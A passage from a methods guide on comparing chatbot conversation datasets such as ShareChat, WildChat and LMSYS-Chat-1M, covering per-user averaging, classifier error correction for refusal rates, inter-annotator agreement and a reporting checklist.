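Whether the conversations were shared or logged may not be the cause either. Yan and colleagues list preserved reasoning text only for Grok and Claude, and Biswas and Lin left out Claude. ShareChat's result may therefore come mostly from Grok, while WildChat contains only OpenAI's models. If so, no model has reasoning text in both collections, and comparing the collections can't establish whether sharing matters here.

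For most other questions, researchers can compare ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations with WildChat's from the same model version and months. They can't match LMSYS-Chat-1M by month because, as Kireyev notes, its release has no timestamps.

### Checking users, averages and classifiers

Researchers can limit the number of conversations per user in WildChat, but LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, and Yan and colleagues could count users only for Perplexity. Instead of limiting conversations, researchers can average them by user, as Hicke and Tomlinson did. They averaged each user's conversations within a day, then averaged that user's days, and then averaged across users, so someone with 1,000 conversations counts as much as someone with one.

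Reports should give medians as well as averages. In InVivoGPT, conversations last 16.6 hours on average, but the standard deviation is almost 200 hours. A few conversations that people returned to after weeks or months probably account for much of that average.

Researchers need to check a classifier by hand in each collection, because it may make different errors on different text. Biswas and Lin did this and found no significant difference in accuracy between ShareChat and WildChat, but they checked only cases the classifier had labelled positive. A better sample would also include conversations it had not labelled positive.

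With both kinds of error measured, a researcher can correct the rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose a program detects 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of other replies. If it flags 3.67% of all replies, the true refusal rate is (3.67% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 3%. Even a low false alarm rate matters when refusals are rare. If the true rate were 1%, the program would flag 1.89% of replies, and more than half of those would be false alarms.

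At least two people should label the test examples, because the category may be unclear. Hicke and Tomlinson asked two people whether a chatbot had completed the user's task, and the two agreed on only 62% of conversations. Many of the conversations the program had labelled incomplete contained no task, just a greeting such as "Hi". Topics are also uncertain. Biswas and Lin had three language models sort 200 conversations into OpenAI's seven topics, and agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anyone who reweights by topic should therefore repeat the calculation with a second classifier.

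### What to report

Every report on shared or logged conversations should state:

- the target, including the product, period and group of users
- the exact version of the collection and its release date
- who chose to share or log the conversations, what they had agreed to, and how the collectors found them
- the platforms, model versions, languages and countries, with the number of conversations for each
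- everything that the collection's makers or the researchers removed, including duplicates, templates and flagged conversations
- whether each figure counts messages, turns, conversations or users
- the number of users, if known, and any limit on conversations per user
- the name and threshold of each classifier, with its error rates from a hand check in each collection
- the figures before and after reweighting, the source of the target shares, and the kinds of conversation that are missing
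- whether the result also holds in the other kind of collection
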